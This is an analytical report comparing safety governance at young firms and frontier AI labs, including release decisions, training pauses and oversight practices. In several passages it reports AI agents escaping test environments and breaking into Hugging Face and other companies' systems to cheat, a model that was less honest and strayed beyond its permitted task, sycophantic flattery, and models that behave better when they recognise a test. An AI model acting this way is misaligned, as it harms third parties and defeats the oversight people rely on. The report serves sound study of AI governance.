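The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and its co-founder and chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. The car's error was a software fault that Cruise could fix, but the company's failure to tell officials about the error did much more damage to the business.

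Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, expanded more slowly at first. It began working on driverless cars in 2009 but opened its San Francisco service to everyone only in June 2024. It also publishes detailed crash data. Kusano and other Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. At the US rate of about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles, so the data couldn't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Cruise had also published favourable data in 2023, so publishing such data isn't proof of good governance.

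Waymo has had faults too. In February 2024 it recalled the software in 444 cars after two of them hit the same towed pickup truck. It issued further recalls after a car hit a utility pole and others ran into gates and chains. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Judging by the number of cars in the first and last of these recalls, its fleet seems to have grown about sevenfold in 22 months, so Waymo is no longer a simple example of slow growth.

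School buses were a more serious test for Waymo. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars by late November 2025, several of them after the company updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day, and Waymo refused. In January 2026, federal accident investigators opened an inquiry. The same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and road safety regulators began to investigate that crash.

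Waymo's record still looks much better than Cruise's, but the comparison covers only two companies, and luck played a part. Waymo never had to explain a crash like the one in October 2023, so nobody knows how it would have behaved. It also had more experience and a richer parent company.

### Independence, information and authority to stop

Stopping a danger seems to require both information about it and people with the power and will to act. Information alone was not enough at the FAA, which had data on thousands of close encounters near Washington, or at Cruise, where more than 100 people knew about the dragging. The NRC had the power to close Davis-Besse, but its inspectors misunderstood what they saw.

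Independent oversight matters most when the people deciding have a lot to gain from going ahead, as founders and investors usually do. It is not always necessary. Paul Berg and Janet Mertz dropped their virus experiment in 1971 although no outside body could have forced them to.

One body doesn't have to provide all three. NASA can't punish pilots, which is partly why they trust it with reports of their mistakes. INPO depends on the NRC to close plants. The US Navy divides these powers within a single organisation. It lost a submarine outside combat about every three years between 1915 and 1963, when 129 people died in the sinking of the *Thresher*. It then set up the SUBSAFE safety programme. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only designs that a separate technical office has approved, and another office enforces the safety rules. When the Deepwater Horizon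 commission reported, the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar combination for AI companies. Auditors would have access to confidential information and be financially independent of the companies they inspect.

The evidence that all three are needed comes from only a few cases. Theranos, Cruise, Davis-Besse and the Washington collision are all famous failures, and nobody has counted the companies that lacked one of the three and never had an accident. The larger studies of start-ups avoid this problem, but they measured business success. The table includes two practices from earlier sections for comparison.

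| Practice | How it works | Best evidence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controls | Show managers problems and limit what employees can do alone | 78 start-ups; faster growth, but no data on harm | Leaders who can't bypass them |
| Replacing the founder | Brings in a more experienced leader | 11,929 start-ups; more successful sales and share offerings, but no data on harm | A good successor and a board with enough votes |
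| Independent directors | Settle disputes between founders and investors | 7,780 start-ups; data on who controls boards, not on harm | Relevant expertise and real voting power |
| Peer inspection | Experts from other companies find problems and press for repairs | Large improvements at US nuclear plants, without a comparison group | A regulator that can close plants, and insurers that see the grades |
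| Near-miss reporting | Reveals dangers before an accident | No reports to the FAA in six months, but over a million to NASA | Protection for people who report, and somebody with a duty to act |
| Openness with regulators | Lets outsiders judge a fault and demand repairs | Cruise and Waymo only | Staff who volunteer bad news |
| Separate custody of assets | Keeps customers' property out of the company's reach | Two companies in the FTX group | A custodian or local managers the owner can't overrule |
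| Permission before human trials | Lets a regulator refuse or halt a trial | Drug regulation; failed to prevent Jesse Gelsinger's death | Prompt and honest reports of harm |

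## Are frontier AI labs under the same conditions?

Frontier labs are short of time and have raised far more money than any of the young companies described so far. It is harder to judge whether they are inexperienced, because most of their employees are recent hires but many of their researchers have worked on AI for years.

### A new model every few months

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions three more versions by late October. OpenAI has kept a similar pace. David Robinson, who left the company in October 2026, led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, or one every three and a half months, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International,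 2026).

In Eisenhardt's study of microcomputer firms, fast teams took 2.8 months to make a major decision and slow teams took 14. At OpenAI's launch pace, a team that took 14 months to make a decision about one model would see about four more launches before it finished.

The models also improve quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for the same tasks. For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the human time to the model's chance of success, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model itself may not take 12 hours.

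In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10) and about 15-fold during a decision that takes 14 months.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that a consistent error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Cotra puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

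It is also unclear how far the results apply to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has clearly accelerated since 2024, but warns that it may have accelerated less on tasks whose results are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with the labs' data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

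Managers at a lab therefore know that their models are improving fast but not exactly what the newest one can do, which is typical of a high-velocity environment.

### New staff and a short record

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even if nobody left, 82% of its staff had joined in the previous 21 months, and the chance that two randomly chosen employees had both been there at the start of that period was about 3%. If the company grew at a steady rate, about 63% of its employees had joined within the past year.

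Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI after about a year, gave a similar account of the company in July 2025. It had grown from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while he was there, which put him in the top 30% by tenure. He wrote that this growth had broken its reporting lines, hiring process and ways of communicating. Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" after three and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

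Senior people come and go too. OpenAI's first chief revenue officer left in August 2026 after about eight months, in the same week that its long-serving former chief operating officer announced his departure (凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026)). Anthropic's leadership has more continuity. Its seven co-founders will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale.

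Many of the labs' researchers did similar work at universities or rival labs, so a recent hire isn't necessarily a novice. But their experience is mostly in building AI. Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He couldn't have known everyone in a company of thousands, but his complaint resembles Fredrickson's regret that Asilomar had too few experts on infection.

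The labs also have few past launches to learn from. Even if all 12 launches Robinson worked on had gone perfectly, they would have ruled out only serious failure rates above about 22%, and each new model differs from the last. But the labs learn quickly about common faults because so many people use their products. OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026, so a fault that affected one in 100,000 of them would show up about 90 times. Use of current models can't reveal a danger that appears only in the next, more capable model.

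### More money than the dot-coms had

In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in a deal that valued the company at $730 billion before the new money (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). All internet start-ups together raised $17 billion in the first three months of 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom. OpenAI's deal was more than three times as large, adjusted for inflation.

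OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, when it lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). That is a loss of about $1.60 for each dollar of sales, compared with 44 cents at Amazon in 1999 and more than $10 at Pets.com. By August 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). The listing is now expected in 2027 (Parekh, 2026).

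Anthropic has grown even faster, from $1.2 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this was an accounting effect. As Anthropic's value rose, it had to record a higher cost for notes that investors could exchange for shares. It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. In November it sold shares to the public, with a target valuation of $1.02 trillion.

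Anthropic is therefore in much better financial health than most dot-coms were, but it has promised to buy about $800 billion of computing power. That is about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company needs to keep growing to pay. Expectations are also high, and Mowshowitz called the 45% rise in its revenue between the second and third quarters "not good growth".

xAI, Elon Musk's lab, raised $20 billion in January 2026 and became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, the next month. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June.

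Some of the labs' investors are also their suppliers, so they have a motive to invest that ordinary venture funds lack. Amazon and Nvidia provided $80 billion of the $110 billion OpenAI raised, and both sell it computing power or chips. They can profit from OpenAI's expansion even if its shares never rise in value.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind faces the same rivals but doesn't depend on outside investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had more than $400 billion of revenue in 2025, mostly from advertising. Alphabet could pay for a long delay out of its profits. Google also has decades of experience running software that billions of people use, and it has established routines for security and legal review.

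A lab with a mature parent company still has some reasons to hurry. If people ask a rival's chatbot instead of searching on Google, Alphabet could lose some of the advertising revenue that funds the rest of the company. DeepMind is still a useful comparison because, if inexperience and investors' money were the main causes of hasty releases, Google should be noticeably more careful than its younger rivals.

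### Which earlier industries the labs resemble

None of the earlier industries had all of the labs' features, so each feature has a different closest match.

| Feature of frontier labs | Closest earlier case | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Major products every few months | Microcomputer makers | Engineers knew fairly well what a new computer could do before they sold it |
| Staff more than doubling each year | ValuJet | Other airlines had already worked out how to maintain aircraft safely |
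| Heavy spending to grow before rivals do | Internet retailers | The labs have much larger revenues, and late parcels endanger nobody |
| Researchers who worry about a danger they can't measure | Early recombinant DNA research | Most of the scientists who paused had no investors or customers |
| An accident at one company could damage all of them | Nuclear power | A nuclear plant's design changes slowly, while labs replace their models every few months |
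| Harm could spread around the world | CFC makers | CFCs did their damage over decades, which left time for a treaty |
| The product helps to build its successor | Microcomputer makers, who could design new machines on old ones | The old machines didn't write the design or judge the tests |

### Can the labs afford to be careful?

Unlike a struggling airline, the labs have enough money to pay for long tests, hire specialists and survive a cancelled launch. In 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to check records for unauthorized actions by its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. That was only about half a percent of its revenue, but a poor company couldn't have paid it. The labs also have written safety policies, which few companies this young have had.

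*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several reasons why frontier labs might not spend enough on safety. Founders in young industries tend to be overconfident, and each lab fears that its rivals will capture the market. Safety research also helps competitors who didn't pay for it, so each lab has less reason to fund it. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and recommends compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but these incentives exist whether or not insurance is the answer.

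Wealth also makes it easier to hold a lab responsible, up to a point. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover $1 billion of property damage, the threshold in SB 53, more than a hundred times over. But no lab could pay for a pandemic as bad as Covid-19, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. For harm that large, the threat of a lawsuit gives a lab too little reason to be careful, just as it does for a small company that could cause a moderate loss.

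### Harder to inspect and harder to undo

Engineers can measure how far acid has eaten into a reactor lid. AI researchers can read all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but can't yet use them to work out what the model will do in a new situation, so they have to rely heavily on testing it.

Commercial secrecy makes outside inspection harder still. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep information from other developers. METR had seen the evidence and could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't fully check them. Inspection can still be useful when results are kept secret, as INPO's grades are, but INPO's inspectors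 were examining plants with similar, well-known designs.

A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers faster than CFCs can be removed from the stratosphere. But it can't take back a model once it has published the weights or a thief has copied them. Biologists similarly feared that they couldn't take back escaped bacteria. They could use weakened strains that would probably die outside the laboratory, whereas a copied model works on any suitable computer.

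### When AI helps to build AI

METR's assessment found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI's own work probably explains most of the increase. He also interprets Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI build AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If so, the labs' own success would partly cause the time pressure they face, somewhat like Perlow's speed trap.

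AI may speed up safety testing less than it speeds up model building. Models are best at work that a computer can check, such as code, whereas deciding what to test and interpreting strange results take judgement. If a lab spends 12 weeks building a model and 4 testing it, testing takes a quarter of the schedule. If AI then halves only the building time, testing takes 40% of the new ten-week schedule, and managers in a hurry will be tempted to cut it.

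Labs could hand more of the testing to AI, which would save time and might catch faults that people miss. But the builder and the tester could both miss the same faults. Asilomar's two barriers multiplied the protection only if they failed independently, and a lab that uses the same model to write and review code can't assume that mistakes in the two steps will be independent.

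## How have frontier labs decided on releases and training under pressure?

OpenAI was rushing its safety tests well before AI did much of the work of building models. In May 2024 it launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations and interpret images, after testing it for catastrophic risks in a single week. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

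OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, leaves such decisions to the company's leaders. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. So the leaders who chose GPT-4o's release date were also the ones who could have postponed it.

OpenAI's mistake was to set GPT-4o's launch date before it had the test results. A test helps with a decision only if a bad result would change the decision, and a fixed date makes that less likely. The launch was also a day before Google's annual developer conference, so even a short delay would have lost OpenAI some publicity. One week of testing may well have been enough, though, because GPT-4o was not much more capable than models already in wide use and so was unlikely to bring a new catastrophic danger.

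### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

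That reply is partly reasonable. If a team needs 60 days on average to find a certain fault, and is equally likely to find it on any day, it has a 95% chance of finding it in six months but only 11% in a week. If automation lets the team run ten times as many useful tests a day, the one-week chance rises to 69%. But automated tests mostly look for faults that somebody has already thought of, and two weeks after the report OpenAI released a model with a fault that none of its tests measured.

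### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new, sycophantic version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test before launch measured it. OpenAI decided to launch because of the good results, despite the testers' vague unease.

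By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the updated model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It later said the launch was "the wrong call".

In hindsight, the testers' unease looks more decisive than it was. Still, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that the testers are right exceeds the harm from a delay divided by the harm from a bad launch. If a bad launch does 20 times as much harm as a week's delay, any chance above 5% is enough. A delay should have done little harm here, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't plan to announce it. The results of OpenAI's trials with users were also less reassuring than they seemed. The trials counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so a model that had learned to flatter would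 do well.

This was probably a poor decision even given what OpenAI knew at the time, though the company corrected it within days. OpenAI had previously used tests for faults such as deception mainly to track progress, but it now promised to hold back a launch over such faults, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and users liked the model.

### xAI and Google

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Four days later xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software and instructions around the model. The change had been live for 16 hours, and one of the instructions was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

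Meanwhile, xAI had launched a more capable model, Grok 4, on 9 July, but it didn't publish a safety report on the model until August. Going ahead was defensible if its engineers already knew that the fault lay outside the model, but the public can't tell whether they knew this by then. There was more than one lapse, since ABC15 describes a backlash over both explicit and antisemitic output that followed updates to Grok. An outside assessment reported by Axios found that xAI had a framework for managing risk but no commitment to safety monitoring, and it found little evidence that xAI's spending on safety research was more than minimal.

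Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety and that no report was due yet because the release was experimental. But anyone who subscribed to its chatbot could use the model, and within days free users could too. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

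Google published its report late despite its experience and profits. This suggests that labs hurry more because of competition than because of inexperience or investors' money, although one release is weak evidence. The delay doesn't mean that Google tested too little, and OpenAI had earlier taken nearly three months to publish its own report on GPT-4o.

### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

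In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it only to selected technology and cybersecurity firms because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic said it would wait to offer such a model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. It released a safer version in June.

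This looks like a good decision. The firms that received the model could use it to fix their own software before attackers had anything similar, and Anthropic could still release it more widely later. Rivals didn't immediately take advantage of the limited release, since OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly, although nobody knows what it would have earned from a full release.

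By then the US government was also involved in release decisions. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

A restricted release protects the public only from what outsiders do with a model. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during its own tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the models ran without the safety monitoring Anthropic uses on its public versions.

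### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had a similar failure the same month. Its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off, presumably to see what the model could do without them.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The agents then reached Hugging Face and other companies' customer accounts.

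Security staff see many false alarms, and the people on duty that day didn't know what would follow. But they did know that agents were moving through a network in a way nobody had intended. The alert was a near miss, and the company still had time to act on it. Stopping a test is normally far less disruptive than stopping a product that customers rely on, so, as in the earlier comparison, even a small chance of a break-in was a good reason to stop.

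OpenAI has since changed its default when staff are unsure from continuing work, as in June, to pausing it. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they should pause the work if they can't. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

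### Two weeks without training

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach. "Critical" is the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework and requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI told the White House it would delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

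Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones, and many research projects involving Astra stayed frozen until they met stricter security rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

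OpenAI acted before anyone had shown that Astra was critically dangerous, as a precaution against an uncertain hazard requires. The setback was bearable, since at the pace METR measured, a rival that kept training would have lengthened its models' time horizon by about 9% in two weeks. The longer hold on the largest run probably set the company back further, and OpenAI speaks of "great cost and delays" to its research.

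How much credit OpenAI deserves for the pause depends partly on why it paused. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach. But straight after the breach it had stopped running its advanced models on research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, and then had to check each project before letting it resume. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Work that the company had put off when it was in a hurry now delayed its other work, much as in Perlow's speed trap.

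Anthropic reached a different conclusion that month, saying its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies could have been right, because their models and safeguards differed, but few outsiders had enough information to check.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement about Astra, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and said it would soon release the model widely. Only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that both labs were then trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that they were safe.

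### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI acted with both haste and caution in September 2026. It launched GPT-6 Astra early in the month and two more models, Sol and Luna, about three weeks later. It then disclosed that agents had escaped from another test environment, and paused training for the second time in three months. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the pace of releases as "breakneck".

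OpenAI had expected the new model to be much better at working without human help. But in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, it was less likely than its predecessor to stay within the task it had permission to do, and less honest about what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Associated Press reported that OpenAI delayed the model because of concerns raised by its researchers (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

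The comparison with April 2025 is encouraging. OpenAI launched then with test results it liked, despite doubts from its experts. In 2026 it stopped before launching a more capable product that had bad results on honesty, as it had promised to do after the sycophancy episode.

Stopping was easier this time for other reasons too. The evidence was a test score rather than a feeling. GPT-6 Astra had just gone on sale, so OpenAI already had a strong product. The announcement also came a day before the heads of AI companies met President Trump in Washington, when a display of restraint was useful. None of this makes the decision worse, but OpenAI gave up less than it would have by withholding its only competitive model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

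### The dispute over iterative deployment

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and helped draft its safety framework, resigned a few days after the company shelved GPT-6.1. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he criticised OpenAI's reliance on iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step and improving safeguards as problems appear in use. Bot Mutiny quotes his argument that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing" as models become more capable.

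OpenAI argues that use reveals problems that tests miss. In safety standards quoted by ConductAtlas, it says that releasing models in increments lets it learn and make improvements "before more powerful models are released". In reply to Robinson, a spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026).

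Both are right that failures happen and that companies learn from them, but they disagree about whether a lab can learn fast enough. Suppose each new generation of models causes half as many failures as the last because the lab has learned from experience, but each failure does three times as much harm. Total harm then rises by half with every generation and is about five times as high after four. To keep it level, the lab would have to cut failures by two-thirds each time. Nobody has measured how quickly failures decline or how quickly the harm from each one grows at a frontier lab.

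The sycophancy episode supports OpenAI's position. The company's tests had missed the problem, but users exposed it within days and the company could restore the old version. The breach of Hugging Face supports Robinson's position. It happened in a test, before any release, so a gradual release couldn't have prevented it, and some of the harm fell on other companies. Robinson asks readers to imagine similar agents acting as ransomware gangs that lock hospitals out of their systems. A lab may learn a great deal from the first failure of that kind, but only after patients have been harmed.

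Robinson wants labs to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where several independent safeguards keep one human error from becoming a disaster. He adds that new rules and laws won't be enough without a change of culture. But nuclear engineers know much more about how reactors fail than AI researchers know about how models fail. Airlines and nuclear plants also learned many of their safeguards from accidents. Robinson at least partly accepts that AI researchers lack this knowledge, since he also calls for a new science of controlling dangerous agents, so he is mainly arguing for going more slowly until that science exists.

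Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes online comments suggesting that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Disclosure would be useful, but a former employee who still owns shares stands to lose money if his criticism hurts the company. Robinson's wealth also has no bearing on whether failures are growing.

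OpenAI has since moved some way towards his position. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post proposing that developers be required to show adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Iterative deployment, by contrast, relies more on correcting problems afterwards. OpenAI wants the rules to apply to all labs, because one that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the thresholds would be or how a lab would pass them.

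### What worried the labs' own staff

In November 2026 Axios published an account of disagreements inside OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the companies' discussions. According to a summary in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to go. Some experts thought people could keep control of AI even if it became much more capable, while others wanted to pause training new models.

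They were most concerned about models that the companies used internally but had not released. Many also worried that models can now recognise a test and behave better during it. This affects every decision described here because the labs rely so heavily on tests. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, the chance rises to nearly 6%, but managers see the same passing result.

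Twenty interviews are a small sample of the many thousands of people the two companies employ, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to reporters. But the concern about internal models has outside support. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the labs often hadn't been through much safety testing, and that the tests labs publish may not reflect how they use the models. The July breaches at both companies fit his description.

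Executives share some of the concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that researchers could develop better safeguards. After Anthropic went public in November, he said it wouldn't speed up training or releases until it was confident in their safety, and wouldn't give in to pressure from business or politicians. Trump had called the idea of a slowdown a "hoax" that would help China. Both labs kept building more powerful models.

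Staff may also find it harder to raise the alarm than these public statements suggest. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, argued that OpenAI should explain what kind of information was involved. Companies have to protect their secrets, and the dismissals may have been justified. But colleagues who can't tell whether the three leaked a trade secret or information about a safety problem have a reason to keep quiet, like the pilots who didn't send reports to the FAA.

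### How good were the decisions?

The table judges each decision by what the lab appears to have known at the time.

| Decision | Who decided | Time | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | One week of tests before a fixed date | Weak process, but probably a low risk |
| Launch the flattering update, April 2025 | OpenAI; no names published | No known deadline | Poor, because waiting was cheap and experts had doubts |
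| Launch Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI; no names published | One day after Grok's antisemitic posts | Unclear without knowing what xAI had found out |
| Release Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google; no names published | Safety report about three weeks late | Unclear on safety, poor on openness |
| Restrict Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Two months until a safer version | Good |
| Continue a test after an alert, June 2026 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Weeks before the breach | Poor, because stopping was cheap |
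| Pause training, August 2026 | OpenAI, as its framework required | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Good, though some of the work was overdue |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, after researchers raised concerns | Before an October launch | Good |

In both of the clearest mistakes, someone had noticed a problem, the evidence was hard to interpret, and the people deciding treated doubt as permission to continue. A rule about what to do when in doubt would have helped more than extra time. OpenAI adopted such a rule after each mistake.

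Most of the good decisions came in 2026. The labs may have become more careful, or the danger may have become harder to ignore. A company that has kept the same threshold since 2024, such as stopping at a 10% chance of serious harm, will stop more often if its models are more dangerous, without becoming more careful. Pressure from governments also grew over the same period. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is the best evidence of a real change, because OpenAI used a kind of test result that it had earlier treated as background information.

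Any such count is also incomplete, because labs usually don't announce decisions not to launch. Suppose a lab considers 100 models, releases 80 and stops 20 over safety, but announces only three of the 20. Outsiders would count three stopped models out of 83, or less than 4%, when the lab actually stopped 20%. Delays are even harder to see, because a lab that adds a month of testing before it has announced a release date doesn't have to explain the delay.

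Some models, however, go unreleased for reasons other than restraint. In August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it used heavily for its own work and had no plans to release. The company told Axios it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An outsider who counted Model 2 as an example of restraint would give Anthropic too much credit and overlook any risk the model posed inside the company.

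Bad decisions can stay hidden too. The public learned about the alert of 27 June only because a breach followed and OpenAI published a report on it. If the agents had stopped at the edge of the network, the staff's decision would probably have remained unknown. Other alerts like it may have gone unreported. Labs also have more reason to announce a refusal when regulators and investors are watching, so the refusals that become public may not be typical.

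## Which of these governance practices do frontier labs have, and do they bind?

Executives at the labs made most of these decisions. A safeguard binds them only if it can stop or deter them from doing something they want to do. Frontier labs have boards, written limits and outside testers, which is more than most companies their age have. But executives can propose changes to the rules, and they choose many of the people who run these safeguards.

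### Boards that can dismiss the chief executive

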